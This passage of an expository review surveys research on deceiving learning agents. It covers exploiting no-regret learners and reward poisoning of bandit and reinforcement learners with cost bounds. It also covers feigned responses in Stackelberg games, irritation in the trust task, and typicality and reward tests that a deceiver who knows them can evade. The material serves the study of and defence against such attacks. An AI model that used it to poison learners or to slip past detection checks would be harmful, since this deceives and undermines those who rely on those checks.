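A learner takes time to settle on the right reply, though. Suppose the simplified victim has just seen 1,000 rounds of Top, and the deceiver wants to know its reply to 60% Bottom. The right reply is Middle, but the victim will keep playing Left for about 180 rounds and then play Right until about round 5,000 of the query, because Middle starts with a total of −1,000 and gains only 0.2 a round. A deceiver that stops after 1,000 rounds will record the wrong reply. If it waits, the victim will start the next query with an even longer history for the new rounds to outweigh.

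The time needed therefore depends on how quickly the victim forgets. Let Q be the number of queries and ε be how far below V the deceiver is willing to settle. Brown and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most polynomial in Q and 1/ε against a learner that has low regret over every stretch of the game, such as one using online gradient descent. Against an arbitrary no-regret learner, their bound is a polynomial in 1/ε raised to the power Q. For example, if a forgetful victim answers each query within 100 rounds, ten answers take at most 1,000 rounds and twenty take at most 2,000. If another victim gives its first answer after 100 rounds and the total history has to double for each later answer, ten answers take about 51,000 rounds and twenty take about 52 million.

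The exponential time is sometimes unavoidable. Brown and colleagues construct a family of games in which a deceiver needs exponentially many rounds to approach V against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret learner. The mean-based learner is easier to exploit once the deceiver knows its payoffs, but its slow adaptation can make those payoffs much harder to learn.

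The guarantee of V is also weaker with several victims. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the deceiver earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value. The deceiver can still secure a version of that value defined for learners whose replies are correlated.

### When the victim doesn't know its opponent

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, ask instead which learning algorithm the victim should choose when the deceiver has complete knowledge of it. The victim knows its own payoffs and how likely its opponent is to be each of k types, but not which type it faces. It commits to an algorithm. The opponent sees the algorithm and then plays whatever sequence of moves earns it the most.

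To answer this, they describe each algorithm by its menu, the set of all long-run patterns of joint play that an opponent could bring about. The deceiver in effect picks the pattern it likes best. They rely on an earlier proof that all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and that the menu of any other no-regret algorithm includes every pattern on that menu. So once a deceiver knows that its victim has no swap regret, it gains nothing in the long run by finding out which algorithm the victim uses. Against other no-regret learners, knowing the exact algorithm may help a lot because its menu may include additional patterns.

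Those extra items can also benefit the victim. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a game in which the best no-regret algorithm earns the victim strictly more than any no-swap-regret algorithm. The better algorithm offers the opponent an outcome that both sides prefer, and switches to no-swap-regret play if the opponent tries something else. If the victim's algorithm must have no regret, their method finds the best one in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of types. Without that restriction, the method is efficient only if either the game or the number of types is small.

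### Corrupting the rewards

So far, the deceiver has been an opponent whose moves affect the victim's payoffs. In reward poisoning, the deceiver instead alters the rewards before the victim sees them. The usual victim is a bandit algorithm with K options, called arms. The deceiver wants the algorithm to choose a poor arm, the target, almost every time, while keeping the total change to the rewards as small as possible.

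*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) begins with a deceiver that knows the average reward of every arm. Whenever the victim picks an arm other than the target, the deceiver lowers the reward enough to make the target look slightly better. It leaves the target's own rewards alone. A good bandit algorithm, with regret of order log T over T rounds, learns to avoid arms that look worse and picks them only about log T times, so the deceiver has to alter only about log T rewards.

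In practice the deceiver probably doesn't know the averages. Jun and colleagues designed attacks that estimate them during play, against two known algorithms. ε-greedy usually picks the arm with the best record and occasionally picks one at random, while UCB adds a bonus to the record of arms it has rarely tried. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) then presented an attack that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It estimates how much better each arm is than the target, adds a safety margin for error, and subtracts the total from that arm's reward.

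The table gives each cost's order of growth, leaving out constant factors and very slowly growing terms. G is the sum of the gaps in average reward between the target arm and each better arm. σ measures the noise in the rewards.

| What the deceiver knows | Victim | Cost over T rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| average rewards, but not the algorithm | any with regret of order log T | about G log T |
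| the algorithm | ε-greedy | G log T + σK √(log T) |
| the algorithm | UCB | (G + σK) log T |
| the algorithm and T | UCB | σK √(log T) |
| neither the algorithm nor the averages | any with regret of order log T | (G + bK) log T |

In the last row, b reflects the safety margin, which is large at first and shrinks as the deceiver sees more rewards. For two arms whose averages differ by 1, with σ = 0.1 and a 5% error tolerance, Liu and Shroff's formula lets the deceiver lower a reward by up to 2.25 after seeing each arm once, but only by up to about 1.21 after seeing each arm 100 times. In their simulations, the attack changed rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy, and by much more than Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB.

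The row where the deceiver also knows T shows how knowledge of the algorithm can pay. The number of times that UCB returns to each unwanted arm is at most

2 + 9(σ/D)² log T

where D is the extra amount by which the deceiver pushes that arm's average below the target's. For T = 100,000, this is about 106 if D = σ, but only 11 if D = σ√(log T). The deceiver pushes the arm down so hard that UCB almost never tries it again. Jun and colleagues therefore get a lower cost, in long games, than the deceiver who knows every average but uses an attack that works on any algorithm. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also reports an attack on UCB whose cost grows as √(log T), and proves a lower bound showing that this is close to the best possible.

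All these attackers see which arm the victim has chosen before they change the reward. Liu and Shroff note that other researchers have built algorithms that are robust to attackers that must act first. The timing of the attack may therefore matter more than whether the deceiver knows the algorithm.

In reinforcement learning, the victim also moves between states, and the deceiver may know neither the algorithm nor the environment. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, attack a sequence of learners, each of which trains for a fixed number of steps. The deceiver uses the earliest learners to explore. It replaces their rewards with coin flips, so that no action looks better than another and the learners try everything. It then uses what it observes to design false rewards for the rest.

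Their cost is an average per step, and includes a penalty λ whenever a learner doesn't do what the deceiver wants. If n(T) is the most steps in which a learner still acts noticeably worse than its rewards recommend, the bounds are

known environment: (D* + λ) · n(T)/T

unknown environment: C · k₀/L + (D* + m + λ) · n(T)/T

D* is the largest change to a reward that the deceiver needs, C is the cost of an exploration step, and m is the extra change the deceiver accepts because its estimates are imperfect. Since k₀ grows only with log L, exploration becomes a small share of the cost when there are many learners. But halving a small m takes roughly four times as many exploratory learners. The bound also requires that every policy sometimes reaches every state and the learners are fairly good at finding the best policy. A deceiver with enough records of earlier learners can skip the exploration,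 much as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary avoided practising on people.

Rakhsha and colleagues call the attack on a known environment white-box, but it doesn't use the victim's algorithm either, so the difference between their two bounds comes from not knowing the environment. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) come closer to measuring how much it helps to see inside the learner. They limit how much the deceiver can change each reward. A deceiver that adjusts its changes in response to the victim's learning can, under mild conditions, succeed in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, whereas one that can't adjust them needs exponentially many.

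### Victims that feign their responses

A deceiver that has to learn the victim's payoffs usually assumes that the victim responds honestly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows why the victim may prefer to respond as if it had different payoffs. In the paper's example, a defender protects two areas from a poacher but can patrol only one at a time. The defender corresponds to the deceiver, because it studies the poacher's responses in order to use them. The poacher learns how often the defender patrols each area and then attacks one. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the two types are equally likely.

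| Patrol | Attack | Defender | Poacher A | Poacher B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| area 1 | area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| area 1 | area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| area 2 | area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| area 2 | area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the defender does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 from either area and attacks area 1, under the usual convention that the poacher breaks ties in the defender's favor. This gives the defender 0.5. Against type B, the defender does best by splitting patrols equally between the two areas, which gives both sides 0.

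To find out the attacker's type, the defender can patrol area 1 for 60% of the time and watch which area the attacker chooses. An honest A attacks area 1, where it expects 0.6 rather than −0.2, while an honest B attacks area 2. If A attacks area 2 instead, it gives up 0.8 in that round, but the defender mistakes it for B and switches to patrolling each area half the time. A then attacks area 1 and earns 1 a round instead of 0, while the defender earns 0 instead of 0.5.

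Feigning benefits the victim only if the defender thinks the false type is possible and responds to it in a way that suits the victim's real payoffs. The victim must also be better off even though it has to keep acting like the false type, and its later gains must exceed what it gave up during probing. In this example, A gains overall if the number of later rounds is more than 0.8 times the number of probes. Type B has no reason to imitate A, because it would then get a payoff of −0.5 from attacking area 1.

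A defender that expects this deception can remove the incentive for it. When it thinks it has met type B, it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real B attacks area 2. An A pretending to be B must also attack area 2, which earns it −1/3, so it does better to be honest. The defender loses only 0.005 against B and averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared with 0 when A fools it. However, Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, such policies can be hard even to approximate. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies how the victim should choose its false payoffs when the other side learns from its responses or from the payoffs it appears to receive.

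Feigning doesn't always hurt the other player. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player commits first, the second can pretend to value mutual cooperation more than it does. The first player then cooperates because it expects cooperation in return. If the second keeps up the pretence by cooperating too, each gets −1 instead of the −2 from mutual defection.

Even a no-regret learner can feign for a short time. Feigning through ten probes adds 8 to the poacher's total regret, which becomes negligible per round as the game goes on. But if the defender kept the 60% patrol going indefinitely, a poacher that always attacked area 2 would add 0.8 to its regret every round, which a no-regret learner can't do. Feigning is therefore also harder during the long queries that Brown and colleagues need for slow learners than during short ones. A person doesn't have to meet a no-regret guarantee, and may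 be willing to accept the losses from feigning for much longer.

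## Victims that notice, become irritated and withdraw

The poacher who imitates another type keeps playing, but other victims stop cooperating or leave altogether because they object to how the deceiver treats them. A deceiver who assumes that probing doesn't alter the victim runs this risk. Irritation is a shift to uncooperative behaviour after treatment that the victim finds unacceptable, and it can end a manipulation before the deceiver has learned anything useful.

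### What probing costs

Suppose a deceiver has 100 rounds with a victim and spends the first 20 learning how it responds. Every later round then brings a gain of 1. If each probe has a probability q of making the victim leave for good, the deceiver's expected gain is

80 × (1 − q)²⁰

A deceiver that has to probe first can expect to gain 80 if the victim never leaves, 53 if q is 2%, and 10 if q is 10%. One that already knows how the victim responds, from the victim's weights or from records of similar victims, can skip the probing and gain 100. So the knowledge is worth 20 if the victim never leaves, 47 if q is 2%, and 90 if q is 10%.

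A deceiver facing an irritable victim might do better to probe less. Suppose that the interaction lasts 100 rounds, each probe uses one round, and each of the first 20 probes adds 0.05 to the gain from every round after the probing ends. If each probe has a 2% chance of making the victim withdraw, all 20 are still worth making. If the chance is 10%, the best number is nine, which gives an expected gain of about 16, compared with about 10 for all 20. The deceiver then gains only 0.45 a round, because it has less than half of the knowledge it could have had.

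Exploitation may also irritate the victim. The table shows the deceiver's expected gain if every round carries the same risk that the victim leaves, whether the deceiver is probing or exploiting. The deceiver keeps the gain from the round in which the victim leaves.

| Chance that the victim leaves after a round | Deceiver that probes for 20 rounds | Deceiver that needs no probing |
| --- | --- | --- |
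| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 2% | 27 | 43 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 10 |

At 2%, skipping the probing adds about 16, down from 47, because good access doesn't make the victim more tolerant of being exploited.

The constant risk is unrealistic, though. People may put up with one disappointment and walk away after the third, or forgive someone who makes amends.

### Irritation in the trust task

*A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2018) models irritation in the ten-round trust task that Dezfouli and colleagues also used. In this task, an investor hands money to a trustee, who may send some back. The study used existing records of 93 pairs. All the investors were healthy. Of the trustees, 55 had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable relationships, and 38 were healthy people of similar age, IQ and background.

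One pair shows the behaviour to be explained. The trustee returned little in round 3, and the investor invested nothing in round 4. The same happened in rounds 6 and 7. In round 8 the trustee was much more generous, which coaxed the investor into continuing, but only with small amounts. The trustee then kept everything in round 10.

An earlier model, in which players learn about each other's preferences and plan ahead, rarely produced such sudden stops. In simulations of this pair, the investment fell to zero in only 11% of runs after the first poor repayment and 13.5% after the second. That model used the interactive POMDP, which in its original form assumes that one player's actions can't directly change how another values outcomes, so probing a victim can't directly change its preferences.

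Hula and colleagues removed this restriction by giving each player an irritation weight v, which starts at 0. When the partner's investment or repayment is worse than the player expected, the weight rises:

v ← min(v + ζ, 1)

When it is better than expected, the weight falls:

v ← max(v − ζ, 0)

The player's irritability, ζ, can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A player with ζ = 0.5 becomes fully irritated after two disappointments in a row, and two pleasant surprises calm it again. Disappointment depends on the player's expectations, so a deceiver that starts generously may make its later cuts more irritating.

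The player's behaviour is a mixture of calm and irritated play:

P(action) = (1 − v) × P(action when calm) + v × P(action when irritated)

For example, if an investor would invest nothing 5% of the time when calm and 80% of the time when irritated, it will invest nothing 42.5% of the time when v is 0.5. An irritated player does not plan ahead, feels no guilt about earning more than its partner, and ignores everything it has learned about the partner. An irritated investor also values each unit it keeps at least as much as a unit it gets back, because otherwise it might go on investing and fail to punish its partner.

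### Partners who don't see it coming

Players in the model also differ in how irritable they expect their partner to be. The table shows the five starting beliefs, with percentages calculated from the weights that Hula and colleagues chose.

| Starting belief | Probability that the partner is not irritable |
| --- | --- |
| Ignorant | 99.9% |
| Optimistic | 67% |
| Realistic | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 33% |
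| Fatalistic | almost 0 |

The beliefs also differ in how easily evidence changes them. Suppose the partner does something that every irritable type would certainly do and a non-irritable one never would. A realistic player's belief that its partner is not irritable drops from 50% to 8% at once. An ignorant player would still be 91% sure that its partner was not irritable after ten such actions, so it has practically no chance of learning otherwise during the game.

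Hula and colleagues simulated an investor with ζ = 0.5 and forced the trustee to make a poor repayment in round 2. The investor's irritation rose to 0.5, and it cut its investment in round 3. A realistic trustee saw the cut, raised its estimate that the investor was irritable from 50% to 58%, and made a better repayment than the investor expected. Cooperation recovered and lasted almost to the end. When both players were instead ignorant, the trustee missed its chance to make amends. The investor became fully irritated and invested little from then on, so both players earned far less than they could have.

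The realistic trustee can't read v, which is part of the victim's internal state, but can estimate it from the size of the investments well enough to know when to stop pushing. An ignorant trustee has the same black-box access and sees the same investments, but doesn't know what to look for in them.

All players in the model begin calm, and none takes its own future irritation into account. Hula and colleagues base this on observations that calm people are bad at imagining how they will act in a heated state. An investor therefore can't plan to use its temper as a threat, although an aware trustee will still respond to the chance that the investor becomes irritated.

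### How well the model fits

The table shows the average probability that each version of the model assigned to the choices people made. The researchers grouped the choices into five options, so random guessing would give 20%. The figures for the first two versions are calculated from Hula and colleagues' reported fit. Risk aversion here means an investor's reluctance to part with money, whatever the partner does.

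| Model | Investors | Trustees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model | 27% | 32% |
| With risk aversion | 38% | 39% |
| With risk aversion and irritation | 43% | 47% |

Adding irritation improved the fit for both roles, but for investors, risk aversion accounted for most of the gain. The evidence for irritation is also much stronger for trustees (p < 10⁻¹²) than for investors (p = 0.006). In the full model's simulations of the pair described above, the investor cut the investment to zero in 43% of runs after the first poor repayment and 53% after the second, so the model reproduces sudden stops much better than the earlier one did.

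The model fits seven parameters, with 28,800 possible combinations, to only ten choices per person. Hula and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncomfortable, but they could generally recover the right parameters from data the model itself had generated, which gives some reassurance about the fitting procedure. The percentages describe choices already used to fit the model, so they may overstate how well it would predict new ones. The researchers also inferred irritation from the choices alone, and a person may stop investing for other reasons, such as deciding to teach the trustee a lesson.

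The model did help to explain why cooperation broke down more often with some trustees. Hula and colleagues call a trustee "perilous" if it either feels no guilt about earning more than the investor or doesn't know that the investor can become irritated. Of the trustees with borderline personality disorder, 60% were perilous, compared with 29% of the healthy ones. Once the researchers separated perilous trustees from the rest, they found no difference in average investments or repayments between the borderline and healthy groups. However, they defined the category after examining the same data, so it needs testing on new people. If it is confirmed, some perilous trustees exploit their partners deliberately, while others do it because they don't notice that the investor is getting annoyed.

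### Reactance

Psychologists also study reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Jack Brehm, a psychologist, introduced the term in 1966. A shopper who feels pushed towards one product may choose another for that reason alone. In a typical experiment, people read a forceful message or lose one of their options, and the researchers measure how angry they are, how much they argue back, or how attractive the lost option has become.

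This evidence is only indirectly relevant to probing. Such experiments usually involve a single, open attempt at influence and often rely on self-reported feelings or intentions, so they don't show how many small tests a person will tolerate before ending a long interaction. Reactance also depends on feeling pressure. The people in Li and Yin's study generally noticed nothing odd about the manipulated explanations, so they had little reason to resist.

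A deceiver can therefore reduce reactance by hiding its aim. It is harder to prevent irritation this way, at least in the trust task, because a poor repayment disappoints the investor whatever the reason for it.

### Noticing without understanding

An irritated investor reacts to individual disappointments. Alon and colleagues extend this idea to a victim that checks whether its opponent's behaviour as a whole makes sense. They compare it to ants guarding a nest against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards may not understand the disguise, but they can notice that the parasite is eating instead of working.

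Giving the victim a greater depth of mentalising does not fully protect it, because some opponents will always be deeper and a player can also lose by reasoning too deeply. *Mindgames* (Dayan, 2023) describes a contest in which about 1,500 readers of the *Financial Times* chose a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average won. Many chose 33, which is two thirds of 50, and many others went one step further and chose 22. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, but the readers who chose 0 lost because the average was about 19, which made 13 the winning number.

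Alon and colleagues' victim keeps its limited depth and its usual way of updating beliefs, but after every round it also runs two tests on each type of opponent on its list. In the ultimatum game, for example, the victim is the receiver, and its list contains a random sender and two threshold senders.

To test whether a sender's behaviour is typical, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type of sender and compresses each sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The receiver then compresses the real offers and checks whether they shrink by a normal amount for a given type. The parameter δ sets the normal range. If δ is 0.1, the result must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated results, and if δ is 0.3, between the 30th and 70th. This test is likely to catch a sender that offers 0.1 eleven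 times in a row, which the receiver would miss using Bayes' rule alone.

A simpler version of the test works when a type's choices don't depend on what happened before. The victim checks whether the frequency of each of the opponent's actions is within a relative error of δ of the expected frequency. If it expects an action 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, any frequency from 72% to 88% passes. A larger δ makes this version more lenient but makes the gzip version stricter.

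**The test of cumulative reward.** The receiver also simulates how much it would have earned by now against each type, and checks whether its real total falls between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. A larger ω therefore narrows the band. (Some passages in the paper describe a small ω as the stricter setting, but the algorithm works this way.)

Suppose the sender opens with 0.4 and then drops to 0.1. The opening offer makes the receiver take it for a random sender. If we assume for simplicity that the receiver accepts every offer, the reward test for the random type looks like this:

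| Round | Offer | Receiver's total | Lowest total that passes if ω = 0.1 | Lowest total that passes if ω = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The stricter test catches the deceiver in round 2 and the more lenient one in round 3. To pass the test for all 12 rounds, a sender would have to hand over about 4.6 units if ω is 0.1 or 5.4 if it is 0.3. Without the test, it could hand over only 1.5.

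The receiver removes a type from its list as soon as that type fails either test in any round. It never reconsiders a removed type, because Alon and colleagues assume that an opponent can't change type during a game. When no types are left, the receiver stops choosing actions by its beliefs and switches to an out-of-belief policy. It can do this without working out what the sender wants or how the deception works.

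Companies that offer machine-learning models online can similarly monitor for suspicious sequences of queries and restrict the accounts that send them.

### Permanent refusal and minimax

The right out-of-belief policy depends on the game. In the ultimatum game, where both players can gain, the receiver refuses every offer from then on. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation a grim trigger. In a zero-sum game, the victim uses minimax, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

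Alon and colleagues test minimax in their game with two payoff tables, one of which is below. Each number is what the row player gains and the column player loses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

The row player knows that this table is in force but bluffs by playing Bottom, which would suit the other table. A column player that reasons more deeply exploits the bluff by choosing Right, making the bluffer the victim. The typical-behaviour test detects this because no opponent that the bluffer can model would keep choosing Right. The reward test can't help because the players don't see their payoffs until the end. The worst outcome is 0 for Top and −2 for Bottom, so the victim uses minimax and plays Top, which is the honest move, only because it is safest. The column player then does best by choosing Middle, and both players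 get 0.

In the ultimatum game, the simulated deceivers knew about the tests, so they varied their offers more and kept the receiver's total within the permitted band for as long as this was worthwhile. They still posed as random senders. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

A lower ratio doesn't always mean the victim earns more. Suppose an undefended receiver gets 1.5 units while the sender keeps 10.5, a ratio of 7. If the sender instead offers 0.3 in each of four rounds and the receiver then refuses everything, the receiver ends up with 1.2 and the sender with 2.8. The ratio falls to 2.3, but the receiver also earns less.

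The receiver's own earnings depended heavily on the settings and the type of deceiver. Alon and colleagues compare these earnings with 0.1 a round, which is what a fully exploited receiver gets. Against a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1, the best combination of settings doubled this to 0.2, but other combinations cut the receiver's reward by more than half. Against a deceiver with a threshold of 0.5, the receiver did better than 0.1 only when δ and ω were both 0.1. Under every other combination, the deceiver triggered the refusal quickly and both sides earned little.

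### A deceiver that knows the tests

These deceivers can simulate the receiver's beliefs, both tests and the policy that follows, so they know which offers will pass. Alon and colleagues describe the result as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The tests force the deceiver to behave more like a random sender, and so pay more, but they don't make it reveal its preferences. When the deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 could no longer pass the tests profitably, it triggered the refusal.

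A deceiver with only black-box access would find the tests much harder to evade. It would have to discover the limits by approaching them, which is especially risky because the refusal is permanent. It could practise on other receivers with the same settings, but a designer could make this less useful by giving each receiver different settings. Alon and colleagues suggest that learning the settings during play might help, but warn that a clever opponent could then manipulate the learning.

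A deceiver that knows the tests can pass as random more reliably than a truly random sender. With ω = 0.3, only opening offers from 0.3 to 0.7 pass the reward test for the random type. A truly random sender makes an offer outside this range 6 times out of 11, while a deceiver that knows the test always stays within it.

False alarms were therefore common in the simulations. With both parameters at 0.1, the probability of wrongly rejecting a random sender stayed below one half, but with strict settings it rose almost to 1. Even lenient settings reduced the receiver's average reward from a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. This is partly because the tests run after every round and a rejected type is never reconsidered, so a harmless partner has many opportunities to fail.

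Alon and colleagues also assume that the victim's list is complete apart from deeper opponents. In practice, all its models might fail because the designer described an ordinary partner slightly wrongly, or because the partner made a few mistakes. Unusual generosity can also trigger the reward test, because the band has an upper limit. A designer could remove that limit, but the victim would then be less wary of a partner who is generous in order to betray it later. A deceiver is also harder to identify if everyone behaves erratically.

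A less drastic response might avoid some of these errors. Alon and colleagues propose replacing the pass-or-fail result with an estimate of how well each model fits. If the players could communicate, the victim could also give a warning before retaliating. Investors in Hula and colleagues' model can already do something similar by investing less, which an aware trustee takes as a signal to make amends.

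### When a self-harming threat works

Permanently refusing offers after discovering the deception hurts the receiver. An offer of 0.1 is still worth more than nothing, so a receiver that weighed each offer separately would accept it. The threat of permanent refusal is therefore credible only if the deceiver believes that the receiver won't reconsider.

A program can make such a commitment if its rule is fixed and the deceiver knows it. Irritation might serve a similar purpose in people. An irritated player in the trust task doesn't look ahead, so the prospect of losing income doesn't stop it from retaliating. Alon and colleagues argue that this kind of retaliation deters others because it is blunt and self-destructive.

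The threat need not be certain. Suppose a sender can deceive the receiver openly, keeping 10.5 units if the receiver gives in or 1.5 if the receiver refuses everything after round 2. Alternatively, it can stay just within the limit for ω = 0.3 and keep about 6.6. If it cares only about money, it will prefer to stay within the limit when the probability of refusal, p, satisfies

1.5p + 10.5(1 − p) < 6.6

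which means that p must be above about 43%.

A sender with a threshold of 0.5 is much harder to deter, because it values only what it keeps above 0.5 in each accepted round. Open deception is worth 4.5 if the receiver gives in and 0.5 if it refuses, while staying within the limit is worth only 0.6, so this sender will comply only if p is above about 97%. The threat works when the deceiver has an acceptable alternative, but treating the receiver fairly is worth almost nothing to this sender.

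The deceiver must also know about the threat. One that doesn't will cut its offers as usual and trigger the refusal. The deceiver then finishes with 1.5 instead of 10.5, but the receiver also finishes with 0.5 instead of the 1.5 it would have earned by tolerating the deception. In a single game, the receiver therefore benefits from the threat only if the deceiver knows enough about it to be deterred. A receiver with such a policy has good reason to announce it, though perhaps without revealing the exact settings.

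### Oversensitive victims and paranoia

A victim that sees deception where there is none resembles a paranoid person. In their study of paranoia, Alon and colleagues suggest that this might come from reasoning too deeply about other people's motives, which is one of two explanations they have proposed. If a friend doesn't wave back in the street, the simplest explanation is that the friend didn't see you. A deeper one is that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, and a still deeper one is that the friend followed you there to upset you. In their simulations, a receiver at level 2 needed an average of five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a receiver at level 0, because the level 2 receiver took into account that a deceiver might pretend to be random.

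The other explanation does not require deep reasoning. A person with a simple model of others and an oversensitive alarm would often find that nobody fitted the model, and conclude that something was wrong without being able to explain what. Researchers have long suggested that such false alarms might be an early step towards paranoid beliefs.

The two explanations can predict opposite behaviour in the ultimatum game. Against a simple threshold sender, the receiver that reasons too deeply accepts low offers it should refuse. The receiver with an oversensitive alarm refuses offers it should accept. An experiment could therefore test people with different levels of paranoia against both threshold and random senders, and record which mistake they make. So far, the evidence for both explanations comes from simulated players.
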